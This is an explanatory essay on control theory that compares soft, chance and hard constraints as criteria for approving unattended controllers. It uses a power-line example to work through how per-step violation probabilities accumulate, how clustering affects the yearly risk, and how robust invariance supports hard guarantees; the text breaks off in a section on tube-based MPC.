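# Chance Constraints and Hard Constraints as Criteria for Deploying Autonomous Control

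## Soft, chance and hard constraints

Control theory is the engineering mathematics of steering a system, such as an aircraft, a chemical plant or an electricity grid, by measuring what it does and adjusting it. Most of these systems have limits, such as limits on temperature, distance or the load a cable can carry. Engineers write these limits as constraints, and can write the same limit as a soft, chance or hard constraint. A soft constraint penalizes violations or bounds them on average, but does not forbid them. A chance constraint keeps the probability of a violation below a stated level. A hard constraint rules out violations at every step, provided that the disturbances acting on the system stay inside a set the engineer fixed in advance.

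The choice among soft, chance and hard constraints may not matter much while a human operator watches the system and can step in. It matters more when a controller will run for years without anyone approving its individual actions. Somebody then has to decide in advance what condition the controller must meet, called the deployment criterion, and what evidence is enough to show that it does. Electricity grids are a good test case because they require very frequent decisions, have many physical limits, and can black out in the worst case.

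### The parts of a control problem

In a simple example, a power line can carry 100 megawatts (MW). Every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year, a controller re-dispatches the generators around the line, raising the output of some and lowering that of others to bring the line's flow to a planned value. Because the forecasts behind each plan are imperfect, the actual flow differs from the planned flow by a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 MW.

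Control theorists describe a system like this with one equation, which Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, take as their general starting point:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

Here k counts the steps. The state x is the information about the system now that is needed to predict it, in this case the flow on the line and the output of the generators. The control input u is the instructions the controller sends to the generators. The disturbance w is whatever affects the system outside the controller's control, such as a drop in wind or a town using more power than expected. The function f gives the next state from x, u and w. A feedback controller, or policy, is a rule that picks u from the measured state. The closed loop is the system running under that rule, measured and corrected at each step.

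The safe set contains all states that respect the limits. For the line, these are the states with a flow of at most 100 MW. A violation occurs when the state leaves this set. It does not necessarily cause harm, since a line that carries 101 MW for five minutes may be undamaged.

Schoellig and colleagues point out that some states in the safe set satisfy every constraint now but lead to a violation that no input can prevent. A line carrying 98 MW could be in such a state if demand is rising fast and only slow generators are available. A lasting guarantee therefore requires a smaller set within which the controller can always keep the system. When there are disturbances, this becomes the problem of robust invariance.

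### The three levels and their formulas

The usual formal statement of the three strengths of constraint comes from robotics. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write each limit j as a function cⱼ that is zero or negative when the system respects the limit. For the power line, c is the flow minus 100 MW. The paper then distinguishes three safety levels.

**Hard constraint (level III).** The limit holds at all times:

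cⱼ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ 0 for every limit j and every step k

This formula contains no probability, so its guarantee depends entirely on which disturbances it covers. In robust control, which builds such guarantees, the engineer specifies a bounded disturbance set W and designs for every w in it. The guarantee does not hold for disturbances outside W. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) similarly require a model that over-approximates the real system's uncertainty and covers everything relevant to safety, though it may be much simpler than the system itself. They hold that the provable methods do not apply where no such model is available.

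**Chance constraint (level II).** The limit holds with at least a stated probability:

Pr(cⱼ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ 0) ≥ pⱼ

The designer tolerates a violation probability of ε = 1 − p, which is called the per-step budget when it applies to each step separately. Brunke and colleagues remark that the formula becomes identical to the hard one at p = 1. This is correct, but the limit then has to hold only "almost surely" (*Event Constrained Programming*, 2025), which means for practically every disturbance that the assumed distribution can produce. If that distribution is a bell curve, its tails never end, so no finite safety margin achieves p = 1. A useful hard constraint therefore always assumes a bounded disturbance set, explicitly or implicitly.

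**Soft constraint (level I).** A soft constraint discourages the controller from violating a limit but does not forbid it. One way to implement this is to add a slack variable s ≥ 0, relax the limit to c ≤ s, and penalize the slack. Schoellig and colleagues give the usual form of the penalty, λ₁‖s‖₁ + λ₂‖s‖₂², where the linear term adds a fixed penalty per unit of violation and the quadratic term penalizes large violations disproportionately. In well-behaved (convex) problems with a high enough λ₁, the soft problem has exactly the same solution as the hard one whenever the hard one has a solution, so violations occur only where no plan could have avoided them. A soft constraint can therefore be strict, but how strict it is depends on penalty weights that somebody has to choose.

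The other soft form, common in reinforcement learning (where a controller learns by trial and error), bounds an expected total:

E[Σₖ cⱼ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)] ≤ dⱼ

In this version, c measures how severe a violation of the limit is, and d is a budget for the whole run that constrains only the average. If c is the size of the overload in megawatts, a budget of 50 MW permits either fifty overloads of 1 MW or one of 50 MW, although these affect the line very differently.

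Real controllers mix the levels. According to Brunke and colleagues, they typically place hard constraints on inputs, since an actuator cannot exceed its physical range, and possibly soft constraints on states. Some papers hold fairly firmly that power grids need hard constraints. Krasowski and colleagues list energy grids among the applications where hard guarantees are necessary, along with autonomous driving and robots that work beside people. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) includes voltage limits in power systems among the cases where even one violation is catastrophic. Neither work argues the point at length for grids, and it depends on how much harm a violation is thought to do.

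### What the probability covers

"The limit holds with 99% probability" can mean at least three things, depending on which limits and which steps fall inside the probability.

The narrowest chance constraint covers one limit at one step. Brunke and colleagues' formula has this form, and so does much work on optimal power flow, the calculation of the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand within the network's limits. *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) describes a version with single chance constraints, in which each generator limit and each line limit must separately hold with probability 1 − ε.

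A chance constraint can also cover all limits at one time step together. Suppose a network has twenty line limits and each holds with 99% probability. If the errors on the lines are independent, the chance that at least one line is over its limit is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the lines always overload together, it is 1%, and if they never do, it is 20%. Single constraints allow all three cases, so an operator can't tell from them how likely the whole network is to be within its limits. *DC Optimal Power Flow with Joint Chance Constraints* (2019) instead requires all limits on generation and line flow to hold simultaneously with a given probability. According to the paper, single constraints are generally much easier to solve, which partly explains their popularity.

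The widest scope takes in all limits at all steps. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, state it for a system that never stops:

Pr(xₜ ∈ X for all t ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

where X is the safe set. They call it a joint or mission-wide chance constraint and contrast it with the stagewise kind, which covers the next state only. The vocabulary is a trap here, because the power-flow literature says "joint" for all limits at one moment and Cordiano and colleagues say it for the entire path. "Whole-deployment bound" is a safer name for the latter.

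Under the widest scope, a control rule that looks only at the present state may also not be enough, because the constraint covers the entire history. Cordiano and colleagues therefore add to the state a variable that records whether the system has stayed safe so far, and another that equals 1 only at the first violation. The expected sum of the second variable over time is exactly the probability of ever violating the constraint. A whole-deployment bound can therefore be written as a limit on an expected total, which Brunke and colleagues classify as a soft constraint, as long as the total counts only the first violation. The strength of a guarantee depends more on what the formula counts than on which type of constraint it is.

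How much the scope changes in practice is visible in a simulation by Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025), in *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*. An automated articulated lorry approaches a crossing without traffic rules at the same time as a human-driven one, whose driver may brake or carry on. The planner wants to go first. Börve and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated crossings for each version of the constraint, always with ε = 5%. With the constraint on each time step separately, 4.94% of the runs broke the safety distance at some point. With one constraint over the whole seven-step plan, 1.72% did. (They label these runs collisions, although the limit includes a margin of about 60 cm, so some were near misses.)

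The second figure is well under 5% because the planner, for computational reasons, capped the expected number of violating steps, which can never be smaller than the probability of at least one. The expected number was 0.0499 per run, almost exactly the allowance, but the violating steps clustered in a few runs. In this case the stricter limit only reduced the share of runs in which the lorry got across first without a violation from 50.0% to 47.6%. It would be rash to expect such a small reduction over a hundred thousand steps.

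### Seen from the start, or seen from now

Börve and colleagues also tested a version of the planner that recalculated the probability from each point in the plan at which the driver could make a new decision. In the same traffic, the same 5% limit then produced no violations, and the lorry never went first. The driver was initially as likely to brake as to carry on, and a 5% limit does not allow the planner to disregard an event with a probability of one half. However, a particular sequence of several such decisions can have a probability below 5% when measured from the start of the manoeuvre, and the other versions of the planner disregarded such sequences.

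The power line has the same ambiguity. Suppose a storm ruins the forecasts on one day in a hundred, and on such a day the line has a 50% chance of being overloaded at three in the afternoon. On all other days it has no chance of being overloaded at that time. In January, the probability of an overload at three o'clock on a given day in June is 0.5%, which is within a budget of 1%. On the morning of a storm, it is 50%. Both figures are correct, but the probability from the initial state is an average over everything that might happen in between, so it can be low even if the probability is high on a few days. If the probability is below ε from every state the system could reach, however, it is also below ε from the initial state.

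This distinction separates designs for stochastic model predictive control (MPC). MPC plans over a finite horizon, applies the first action, measures again and replans. Köhler, Geuss and Zeilinger (2023), in *On stochastic MPC formulations with closed-loop guarantees*, compare two representative schemes and trace the difference to the state on which the chance constraint is conditioned.

One scheme conditions on the current measured state. It accounts for the next disturbance by its probability and for all later ones by their worst case, which guarantees that a valid plan will exist at the next step. It becomes very conservative when the largest possible disturbance is much larger than the typical one. The other scheme conditions on the initial state. It imposes the limits, with suitable margins, on a nominal trajectory that it never resets to the measurements, which affect only the cost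 it minimises. This controller therefore still has a valid plan after unfavourable disturbances, but it does not relax its margins after favourable ones, and it is the more conservative of the two as the required probability approaches 1. Köhler and colleagues also build an intermediate scheme that conditions on a state up to M steps in the past and includes the other two as extreme cases.

A bound calculated from the initial state limits how often a controller will violate its constraints over many days like those in the forecast, while a bound calculated from the current state limits the risk over the next few hours. An operator could reasonably want both, but someone approving the controller can't tell from "99.9%" alone which one it provides.

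### The line in numbers

For one limit at one step, with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) error, the chance constraint reduces to simple arithmetic. The planned flow has to stay below the limit by a margin

margin = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the error and Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the normal distribution, which gives the number of standard deviations that an error exceeds with probability ε. *Network-Aware Flexibility Requests for Distribution-Level Flexibility Markets* (2021) uses this formula for local grids, and *Fast Stochastic Post-Fault Replanning for Launch Vehicles under Persistent Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same one to replan a rocket's ascent after a fault. In the grid setting, *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (2015) gives the margin a physical meaning: it is transmission capacity that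 the operator leaves unused as protection against forecast errors.

With σ = 4 MW and a limit of 100 MW, the highest permitted plans are these:

| Requirement at one step | Margin | Highest planned flow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint, ε = 5% | 1.645 × 4 = 6.6 MW | 93.4 MW |
| Chance constraint, ε = 0.1% | 3.090 × 4 = 12.4 MW | 87.6 MW |
| Hard constraint, errors of at most 20 MW | 20 MW | 80 MW |

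Lowering ε from 5% to 0.1% makes an overload fifty times rarer and requires just under 6 MW of extra margin. The hard constraint requires a further 7.6 MW. If errors never exceed 20 MW, the line is never overloaded. If they follow the bell curve with no cutoff, an error above 20 MW is a five-sigma event with a probability of roughly 1 in 3.5 million per step, so the "hard" plan is a chance constraint with a very small ε.

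The margins in this table stay small even at low violation probabilities, largely because the error is assumed to be Gaussian. If the operator knows only the mean and standard deviation of the error, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which holds for every distribution, gives a margin of σ√((1 − ε)/ε). At ε = 5% that is 17.4 MW, so the plan drops to 82.6 MW. At ε = 0.1% it is 126 MW, more than the line can carry. The 2015 work on distributionally robust constraints uses assumptions between these two extremes, such as an error distribution that is symmetric and has a single peak.

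The table has no row for a soft constraint because the planned flow under one depends on the penalty set for overloads. If each extra megawatt of planned flow is worth v and each megawatt of overload carries a penalty of λ, the best plan is the one at which the probability of an overload equals v/λ. This is because one more planned megawatt always gains v but adds a penalty of λ only when the line is overloaded. When λ is twenty times v, the probability is 5% and the controller plans 93.4 MW, as it does under the first chance constraint. If power becomes scarce and v triples while λ stays the same, the controller plans 95.9 MW and the overload probability rises to 15%, whereas a chance constraint would keep the plan at 93.4 MW. Whether to fix the probability or the penalty depends on what an overload does to the line and to the people it serves.

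### Designing a controller and approving one

All of the figures above are design constraints, which are inequalities on predicted flows, under an assumed distribution, in the problem the controller solves at each step. A deployment criterion concerns the closed loop, meaning how the line will behave over the whole period the controller runs it.

Cordiano and colleagues observe that MPC can guarantee its chance constraint for the plan it has just made, but that the probability of a violation along the path the system actually takes is hard to assess, because the controller discards each plan after its first action. A chance constraint also lets the state leave the safe set occasionally, and once it is outside, the next planning problem may have no solution. On the line, for example, a flow of 103 MW might leave the controller with no plan that satisfies its constraint. Designers therefore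 aim for recursive feasibility, the property that a controller able to meet its constraints now will be able to meet them at every later step.

Recursive feasibility alone may not be enough to guarantee that the chance constraints hold. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Initial State and Variance Interpolation* (2023), a separate proof is needed because the safety margins assume a prediction error with a mean of zero, which the scheme does not always maintain. *Recursively feasible stochastic predictive control using an interpolating initial state constraint* (2022) states that designs that drop certain technical requirements typically do not satisfy their chance constraints in closed loop. For linear systems, however, *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) proves that restrictions imposed on the plan carry over to the running system.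 The proof works because the state splits into a random part that the controller cannot influence and a nominal part that it can restrict.

Those proofs assume that the model is accurate, which may not hold once a controller is deployed. Börve and colleagues acknowledge that their planner loses its probabilistic guarantee when it uses a learned model of the human driver instead of the true one. A dispatch controller that uses a learned forecast of wind or demand would have the same problem.

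Chance constraints also differ in the period they cover. A grid operator might accept an unattended controller if the probability of any overload within a year stays below 1%. A designer might offer a controller that limits the probability of overload to ε = 0.1% at each five-minute step. The designer's limit is the smaller number, but it applies separately to each of the 105,120 steps in a year, so a controller that reached it at every step would overload the line about 105 times a year on average. Proponents of hard constraints, per-step budgets and whole-deployment bounds disagree about whether meeting the design constraint at every step is enough to meet the criterion for running a controller unattended.

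## How a per-step violation probability adds up

The 105 overloads a year are an average. The chance of a year without any overload also depends on whether overloads cluster, and on whether the 0.1% holds from every state the line can be in or only as a forecast made in January. Both *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, and *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) warn that a chance constraint on single steps does not automatically carry over to the whole run. Fairly elementary probability is enough to work out what a per-step figure implies for a day, a year or a lifetime, and proponents of hard constraints, per-step budgets and whole-deployment bounds all accept it.

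### The expected number of violations

Let N be the number of steps, and let Iₖ equal 1 if there is a violation at step k and 0 otherwise. The expected value of Iₖ is the probability of a violation at step k, which is ε. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms depend on each other, so

E[number of violating steps] = E[I₁] + E[I₂] + … + E[I_N] = Nε

For the line, the expected number of violations is 105,120 × 0.001, or about 105 a year. If the violation probability is below ε at some steps, Nε is an upper limit on the expected number.

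*The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2013) proves a bound on how often the closed-loop system violates its constraints. Its controller plans at each step against a fresh sample of possible disturbances, and the expected share of violating steps stays below the limit ε over any finite period. With probability one, the long-run share in a single deployment also stays below ε.

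The long-run result does not hold for every system. According to *Disturbance-adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (2025), a limit on the probability of violation carries over to the long-run share of violations under mild regularity conditions such as ergodicity, which roughly means that one long run encounters the same conditions in the same proportions as many separate runs. Suppose instead that a controller has a 0.1% chance of starting with a wrong model of the line, in which case it overloads the line at every step, and that it otherwise never does. The expected number of overloads in a year is still 105, but each deployment has either none or 105,120.

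### The probability of at least one violation

Some controllers keep the violation probability at or below ε from whatever safe state they are in. For these, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, derive a bound by writing the probability of N safe steps in a row as a product of N factors. Each factor is the probability that the next step is safe, given that all earlier steps were. Since each is at least 1 − ε,

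Pr(no violation in N steps) ≥ (1 − ε)^N

The proof assumes that the disturbance has the same distribution at every step, regardless of the state or the time, but it does not require violations to be independent. More generally, the state has to include whatever helps to predict the next disturbance. If the state leaves out the weather, the violation probability can average no more than ε over all the moments when the line carries 85 MW and still exceed ε throughout a storm.

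This bound can be very pessimistic, because ε has to cover the worst safe state, and the system may rarely be in that state. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) gives an example in which a state starts within 0.25 of zero, moves at each step by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, and is safe between −1 and 1. A state at the edge of the safe set has about a 50% chance of leaving it at the next step. Over ten steps, the bound adds up to about 500%, so it guarantees nothing.

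A barrier function, which is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state, gives a better guarantee. If it starts no higher than η and its expected value rises by at most β per step, the probability of leaving the safe set within H steps is at most η + βH. Using a polynomial that rises gradually towards the edges, Laurenti and Lahijanian guarantee at least an 82.75% probability of staying in the safe set for the same ten steps. The guarantee still shrinks linearly as the horizon grows, so a barrier function that gives an adequate guarantee for ten steps may give none for a hundred.

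Other controllers meet ε only as seen from the start, like the line that has a low overload probability in January and a high one on the morning of a storm. The product formula does not apply to them. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, use Boole's inequality for this case: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The sum can be too high because it counts a run with three violations three times, but it can never be too low. Hence

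Pr(no violation in N steps) ≥ 1 − Nε

At ε = 0.1% this bound reaches zero after 1,000 steps, or about three and a half days, and guarantees nothing from then on.

There is also a floor. The probability of at least one violation cannot be lower than the probability of a violation at the single riskiest step, a fact that Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, list as Fréchet's lower bound. If every step has a violation probability of exactly ε,

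ε ≤ Pr(at least one violation) ≤ min(Nε, 1)

If the per-step violation probability ε is one in a million, the probability of at least one violation on the line in a year is between 0.0001% and 10.5%, depending on the correlation between steps.

### The effect of correlation

The controller with a 0.1% chance of a wrong model is at the bottom of the range. Its violations all fall in the same few deployments, so the probability of any overload in a year is 0.1%, although the expected number is 105. If overloads were instead independent from step to step, with the same ε, at least one in the year would be practically certain.

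The probability of at least one overload can be higher than it would be if overloads were independent. Suppose a timing fault overloads the line at every 1,000th step, starting from a random point. Before the first step, each step has a 0.1% probability of overload, but an overload within three and a half days is certain. If overloads were independent, the probability over the same period would be 63%. Patil and Tanaka warn that assuming independence can either overstate or understate the risk.

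Most real disturbances are probably somewhere between these extremes. Suppose storms arrive on one day in a hundred, independently from day to day, and each step has a 10% chance of an overload on a storm day and no chance on other days. The average per step is still 0.1%. The chance of an overload on a given day is about 1%, compared with 25% if the overloads were independent, but a typical storm day has about 29 overloads. Over a year, the chance of at least one overload is 97%, because at least one storm is very likely.

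Statisticians summarise this bunching in one number, the extremal index θ, which lies between 0 and 1. In the limit of rare violations, as *Point processes of exceedances for random walks in random sceneries* (2022) sets out,

Pr(no violation in N steps) ≈ e^(−θNε)

where 1/θ is the average number of violations in a cluster. *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (2026) gives the intuition: n violations form about nθ clusters, and the clusters are independent of each other even though the violations within them are not. For the storms, θ is about 1/29, so the 105 expected overloads amount to 3.65 expected storms. The formula gives a 2.6% chance of a year without an overload, in agreement with the 97% above.

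The lorry simulation by Börve and colleagues showed the same effect on a small scale. When the limit applied to the whole plan, runs that violated the constraint did so for about three steps on average.

Clustering makes a large difference to the yearly probability only when Nε is not far above 1. At ε = 0.1%, even clusters of 29 leave an overload almost certain. At one in a million, the same clusters would lower the yearly probability from 10% to about 0.4%. An operator could use this reduction to justify a looser budget, but would need to know θ. The usual estimate divides the number of clusters in a record by the number of violations, so the record must contain violations. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) notes that θ is hard even to define for general sequences whose behaviour changes over time. Load on a power line changes with the hour and the season.

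Subtracting overlaps from Boole's sum is an alternative that needs no limit theorem. The simplest version in Patil and Tanaka subtracts, for each pair of neighbouring steps, the probability that both are violations. If an overload on the line has a 90% chance of continuing into the next step, the bound for a year falls from Nε to roughly Nε/10. When ε is one in a million, that is a fall from 10.5% to 1.05%.

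Patil and Tanaka tested several such bounds on 100 robot paths, comparing them with 100,000 simulated runs per path. Boole's bound was off by 40.6 percentage points on average. Subtracting the overlaps between neighbouring steps reduced the error to 10.3 points, and choosing the best set of pairs reduced it to 8.6. The neighbour version took 0.18 seconds per path, against 47 seconds for the simulation. Many of these paths had a high risk of collision because the planner had checked only that the intended positions were clear of obstacles. For a system that seldom fails, the errors would be smaller in absolute terms but could still be large relative to the true risk.

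### The line over a day, a year and ten years

In the next table, ε is taken as the actual violation rate and the steps as independent. The planned flows are based on the Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 4 MW.

| ε per five-minute step | Highest planned flow | At least one overload in a day | In a year | In ten years | Expected overloads a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 87.6 MW | 25% | practically 100% | practically 100% | 105 |
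| 1 in a million | 81.0 MW | 0.03% | 10% | 65% | 0.105 |
| 1 in 3.5 million | 80.0 MW | 0.008% | 3% | 26% | 0.03 |
| 1 in a billion | 76.0 MW | 0.00003% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.0001 |

The 80 MW row shows the "hard" plan from the previous section. If the errors follow the bell curve without a cutoff, that plan has a 3% chance of at least one overload in the first year and about a 25% chance over ten years.

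A rate is easier to work with over long periods. If each step lasts Δt, the expected number of violations per unit of time is λ = ε/Δt. If the steps are independent and ε is small, the probability of at least one violation in a period T is close to 1 − e^(−λT). The line has 12 steps an hour, so an ε of one in a million gives 12 violations per million hours, or one every 9.5 years on average. The probability and the expected number are nearly equal when λT is well below 1, which is why the second row has 10% and 0.105 for one year. The gap grows over longer periods because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

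### From a yearly risk to a per-step budget

A regulator is more likely to start from the other end, with a tolerable risk for the year, and ask what each step has to achieve. Wang and Gros rearrange Boole's inequality for this purpose. If the whole mission has to be safe with probability S, it is enough that every step is safe with probability

s ≥ (N − 1)/N + S/N, or equivalently ε ≤ (1 − S)/N

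For a yearly risk of 1%, S is 0.99 and ε is 0.01/105,120, or about 9.5 in a hundred million. The inverse of the product formula, as stated by Mestres and colleagues, is ε ≤ 1 − (1 − 0.01)^(1/N), which allows 9.6 in a hundred million. At this level of risk, the regulator's choice between the two formulas makes hardly any difference.

Wang and Gros observe that s approaches 1 so quickly as N grows that the chance constraint turns into a hard constraint. This nearly happens on the line, where a 1% yearly risk requires a margin of 5.2 standard deviations and a planned flow of 79.2 MW, slightly below the 80 MW of the hard plan. Wang and Gros attribute the conservatism to per-step constraints ignoring the correlation between violations at different steps. If overloads on the line come in clusters of ten, ε can be ten times larger for the same yearly risk.

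How much capacity this pessimism wastes depends on the tails of the error distribution. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) point out in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* that Gaussian tails fall off so fast that an event with probability 0.01% lies only about 20% farther from the mean than one with probability 0.1%. A tenfold error in ε therefore lowers the plan by less than 2 MW, from 81.0 MW with the allowance for clusters to 79.2 MW without it. Under the Chebyshev inequality, the margin for a 1% yearly risk would be about 13,000 MW on a 100 MW line. The margin depends almost entirely on what the operator knows about very rare errors, even though the accumulation formulas are not in doubt.

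The allowed risk also need not be the same at every step, because Boole's inequality only requires the per-step risks to add up to no more than 1 − S. Suppose the line comes near its limit during 1,000 hours of the year and carries so little at other times that the risk is negligible. The operator can then divide the 1% among 12,000 steps instead of 105,120, which gives each an ε of about 8.3 in ten million and raises the permitted plan from 79.2 to 80.8 MW. Control engineers call this risk allocation. Wang and Gros note that optimising the shares leads to a computationally demanding two-stage procedure, and that the result is still conservative because it adds up the risks as if violations never coincided.

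### Step length, limits and units

The yearly risk implied by a given ε depends on the length of the step. Suppose the controller acts every second instead of every five minutes. A year then has 31,536,000 steps, and an ε of one in a million means about 32 expected violating steps a year instead of one every 9.5 years. For Boole's inequality to guarantee a yearly risk of at most 1%, ε can now be no more than about three in ten billion.

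The yearly probability of an overload depends on how often the forecast error changes, not on how often a computer checks the line. If the error changes only every five minutes, the 300 one-second steps in between are all overloads or all safe, and the yearly probability at one in a million stays at 10%. If a new, independent error arrives every second, an overload within the year is practically certain. Shorter steps usually make neighbouring steps more alike, so an assumption of independence that is reasonable at five minutes may be badly wrong at one second.

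Some robot planners estimate the collision risk of a path from the risks at separate points along it, either by adding them or by treating them as independent. Janson and colleagues show that, for Gaussian errors, as the points get closer together, the sum grows without limit and the independence estimate approaches 100%, whatever the true risk of the path. In one of their examples, the true collision probability was about 1%, but adding the risks gave 22.7% and treating them as independent gave 20.4%. The methods also simplify the shapes of the obstacles, which may explain part of the gap. A method that conditioned each point on the earlier ones having been safe gave 2.0%. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) also concludes that, if the risks are treated as independent, every path would almost surely lead to a collision once it is divided finely enough.

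The number of constraints grows with the number of limits as well as the number of steps. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, count m limits over N steps as mN separate constraints. A controller responsible for twenty lines has 2.1 million constraints a year. If each has a one-in-a-million probability of violation and they are independent, the chance of at least one overload in the year is 88%, compared with 10% for a single line.

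The same multiplication applies to many copies of a controller. A company that operates one line with an ε of one in a million would probably see no overload for years. A regulator who approves the same controller for a thousand such lines should expect about 105 overloads a year among them, and would need an ε of roughly one in ten billion per line and step to keep the fleet's yearly risk of an overload at 1%. Copies that share software and forecasts may fail together. The expected number of overloads would stay the same and years without any would be more likely, but many lines could be overloaded at once.

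### Whether a violation is certain in the end

If a controller runs for long enough, a fixed risk at every step leads to a violation eventually. More precisely, if the probability of a violation at the next step, given that there has been none so far, is always at least some fixed p > 0, then

Pr(no violation in N steps) ≤ (1 − p)^N

and the right-hand side tends to zero as N grows. In an example in *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024), even the best possible input leaves a failure probability of at least 30% at every step, so the chance of surviving ten steps is under 3%. With a p of one in a billion the result is the same in the limit, but the average wait on the line is about 9,500 years.

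A per-step budget only caps the risk at each step. The actual risk may be lower or fall to zero, so the budget alone does not make an eventual violation certain. Eventual violation is certain if the risk at every step stays above some fixed positive level.

According to several papers, that floor exists whenever disturbances are unbounded. Mestres and colleagues write that a system with unbounded disturbances leaves the safe set in finite time with probability one. Laurenti and Lahijanian distinguish two cases. If the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves once inside, the probability of lasting safety is the probability of reaching that region without a violation. Otherwise, it is zero. Their example of the second case is Gaussian noise added at every step. The line fits this example if its forecast errors follow the full bell curve, because a new error with the same spread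 arrives every five minutes while the line is in use.

However, it is too broad as a general rule about unbounded disturbances. The probability of ever violating the constraint is the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the first violation happens at that step. Cordiano and colleagues therefore conclude that a whole-deployment bound of ε over an infinite horizon is feasible only if some controller keeps this sum at or below ε. This requires the terms to shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the sum within the bound. With a constant risk p at each step, for example, the probability that the first violation happens at step t is p(1 − p)^(t−1), which also tends to zero, but the terms add up to 1.

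Their example of a system that meets the condition is one that a controller can stabilise in the mean-square sense. Let x be the deviation from a target inside the safe set. Mean-square stability means that the expected squared deviation shrinks by a constant factor,

E[‖xₜ‖²] ≤ cρᵗ‖x₀‖², with ρ < 1

Every unsafe state has a squared deviation of at least some a > 0. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds a with a probability of at most its mean divided by a. The probability of being outside the safe set at step t is thus at most cρᵗ‖x₀‖²/a, and summing over all t gives

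Pr(ever a violation) ≤ c‖x₀‖² / (a(1 − ρ))

With c = 1, ρ = 0.9, a safe set that extends 10 units from the target and a start 0.3 units from the target, the bound is 0.09/(100 × 0.1), or 0.9%, for all time. The disturbances can be unbounded as long as they fade, either because they scale with the deviation from the target and so vanish as the system settles, or because their variance decays over time. When they scale with the deviation, the only region the system never leaves may be the target itself, which the state approaches but never reaches, so Laurenti and Lahijanian's two cases do not quite cover this example.

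A working grid does not settle down like this, because demand and wind keep changing. An operator could still imitate the condition by tightening the risk budget over time, for instance by allowing 0.5% in the first year, 0.25% in the second and half the previous year's risk in each later year. The total would never exceed 1%. If the yearly risk instead fell in proportion to 1/year, to 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.17% and so on, the sum would grow without limit. A violation would then be certain to happen eventually if the years were independent, although it might take an extremely long time. Since no controller runs forever, approval may require only a bound over its planned service life.

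In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove a result for disturbances that persist but stay within known limits. Some starting state remains safe forever with positive probability if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, a region that no sequence of allowed disturbances can push the system out of. The proof assumes continuous dynamics, closed and bounded safe and disturbance sets, and independent disturbances that can fall near any point of their set with positive probability. Under these assumptions, even a 1% chance of permanent safety requires a region in which a hard constraint holds.

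## The case for hard constraints

If a chance constraint allows some probability of violation at each step, the guaranteed probability of a run without violations falls as the run gets longer. A hard constraint keeps that probability at 100% however long the controller runs, provided the disturbances stay within the assumed set. This is the best reason to require a hard constraint for a controller that nobody supervises.

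### Robust invariance

Let W be the disturbance set, and let S be a set of states that all respect the limits. S is robust invariant if for every state x in S the controller has an input u for which

f(x, u, w) ∈ S for every w in W

One input has to work for all the disturbances, because the controller chooses it before it knows which disturbance will occur.

Suppose that the system starts in S and the controller always chooses such an input. If the state is in S at step k, it is also in S at step k + 1, whichever disturbance in W occurs. By induction, the state stays in S forever. Every state in S respects the limits, so the system never violates them. Krasowski and colleagues use the same induction to show that a learning controller that starts in a provably safe state always has a provably safe action available until its run ends.

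Under a hard constraint, every factor in the product formula for N safe steps in a row is 1, so the product is 1 for any N. The proof contains no probabilities, so the guarantee holds even if large errors cluster in storms or an operator installs a thousand copies of the controller. Under a per-step budget, clustering and the number of copies both affect the yearly risk.

On the line, S could contain all flows up to 100 MW. If forecast errors are at most 20 MW, the controller must plan no more than 80 MW for the next step. From 100 MW, this is possible only if the generators can lower the flow by 20 MW within five minutes. If they can lower it by only 15 MW, the lowest possible plan is 85 MW and the next flow could be 105 MW. Starting with a lower flow only delays the overload. From 60 MW, repeated worst-case errors would raise the flow by 5 MW per step and overload the line at the ninth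 step. No invariant set exists in this case, so a hard guarantee requires fast generators as well as a safety margin.

### Tubes, barrier functions and reachable sets

The practical difficulty is to find an invariant set, along with a suitable input for each state in it. A common approach is tube-based MPC, which Brunke and colleagues describe for linear models. It works with two versions of the state. The nominal state x̄ follows the model as if there were no disturbances, and the controller makes its plan for this state. The true state x drifts away from the plan, and a simple feedback rule keeps pushing it back:

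u = ū + K(x − x̄)

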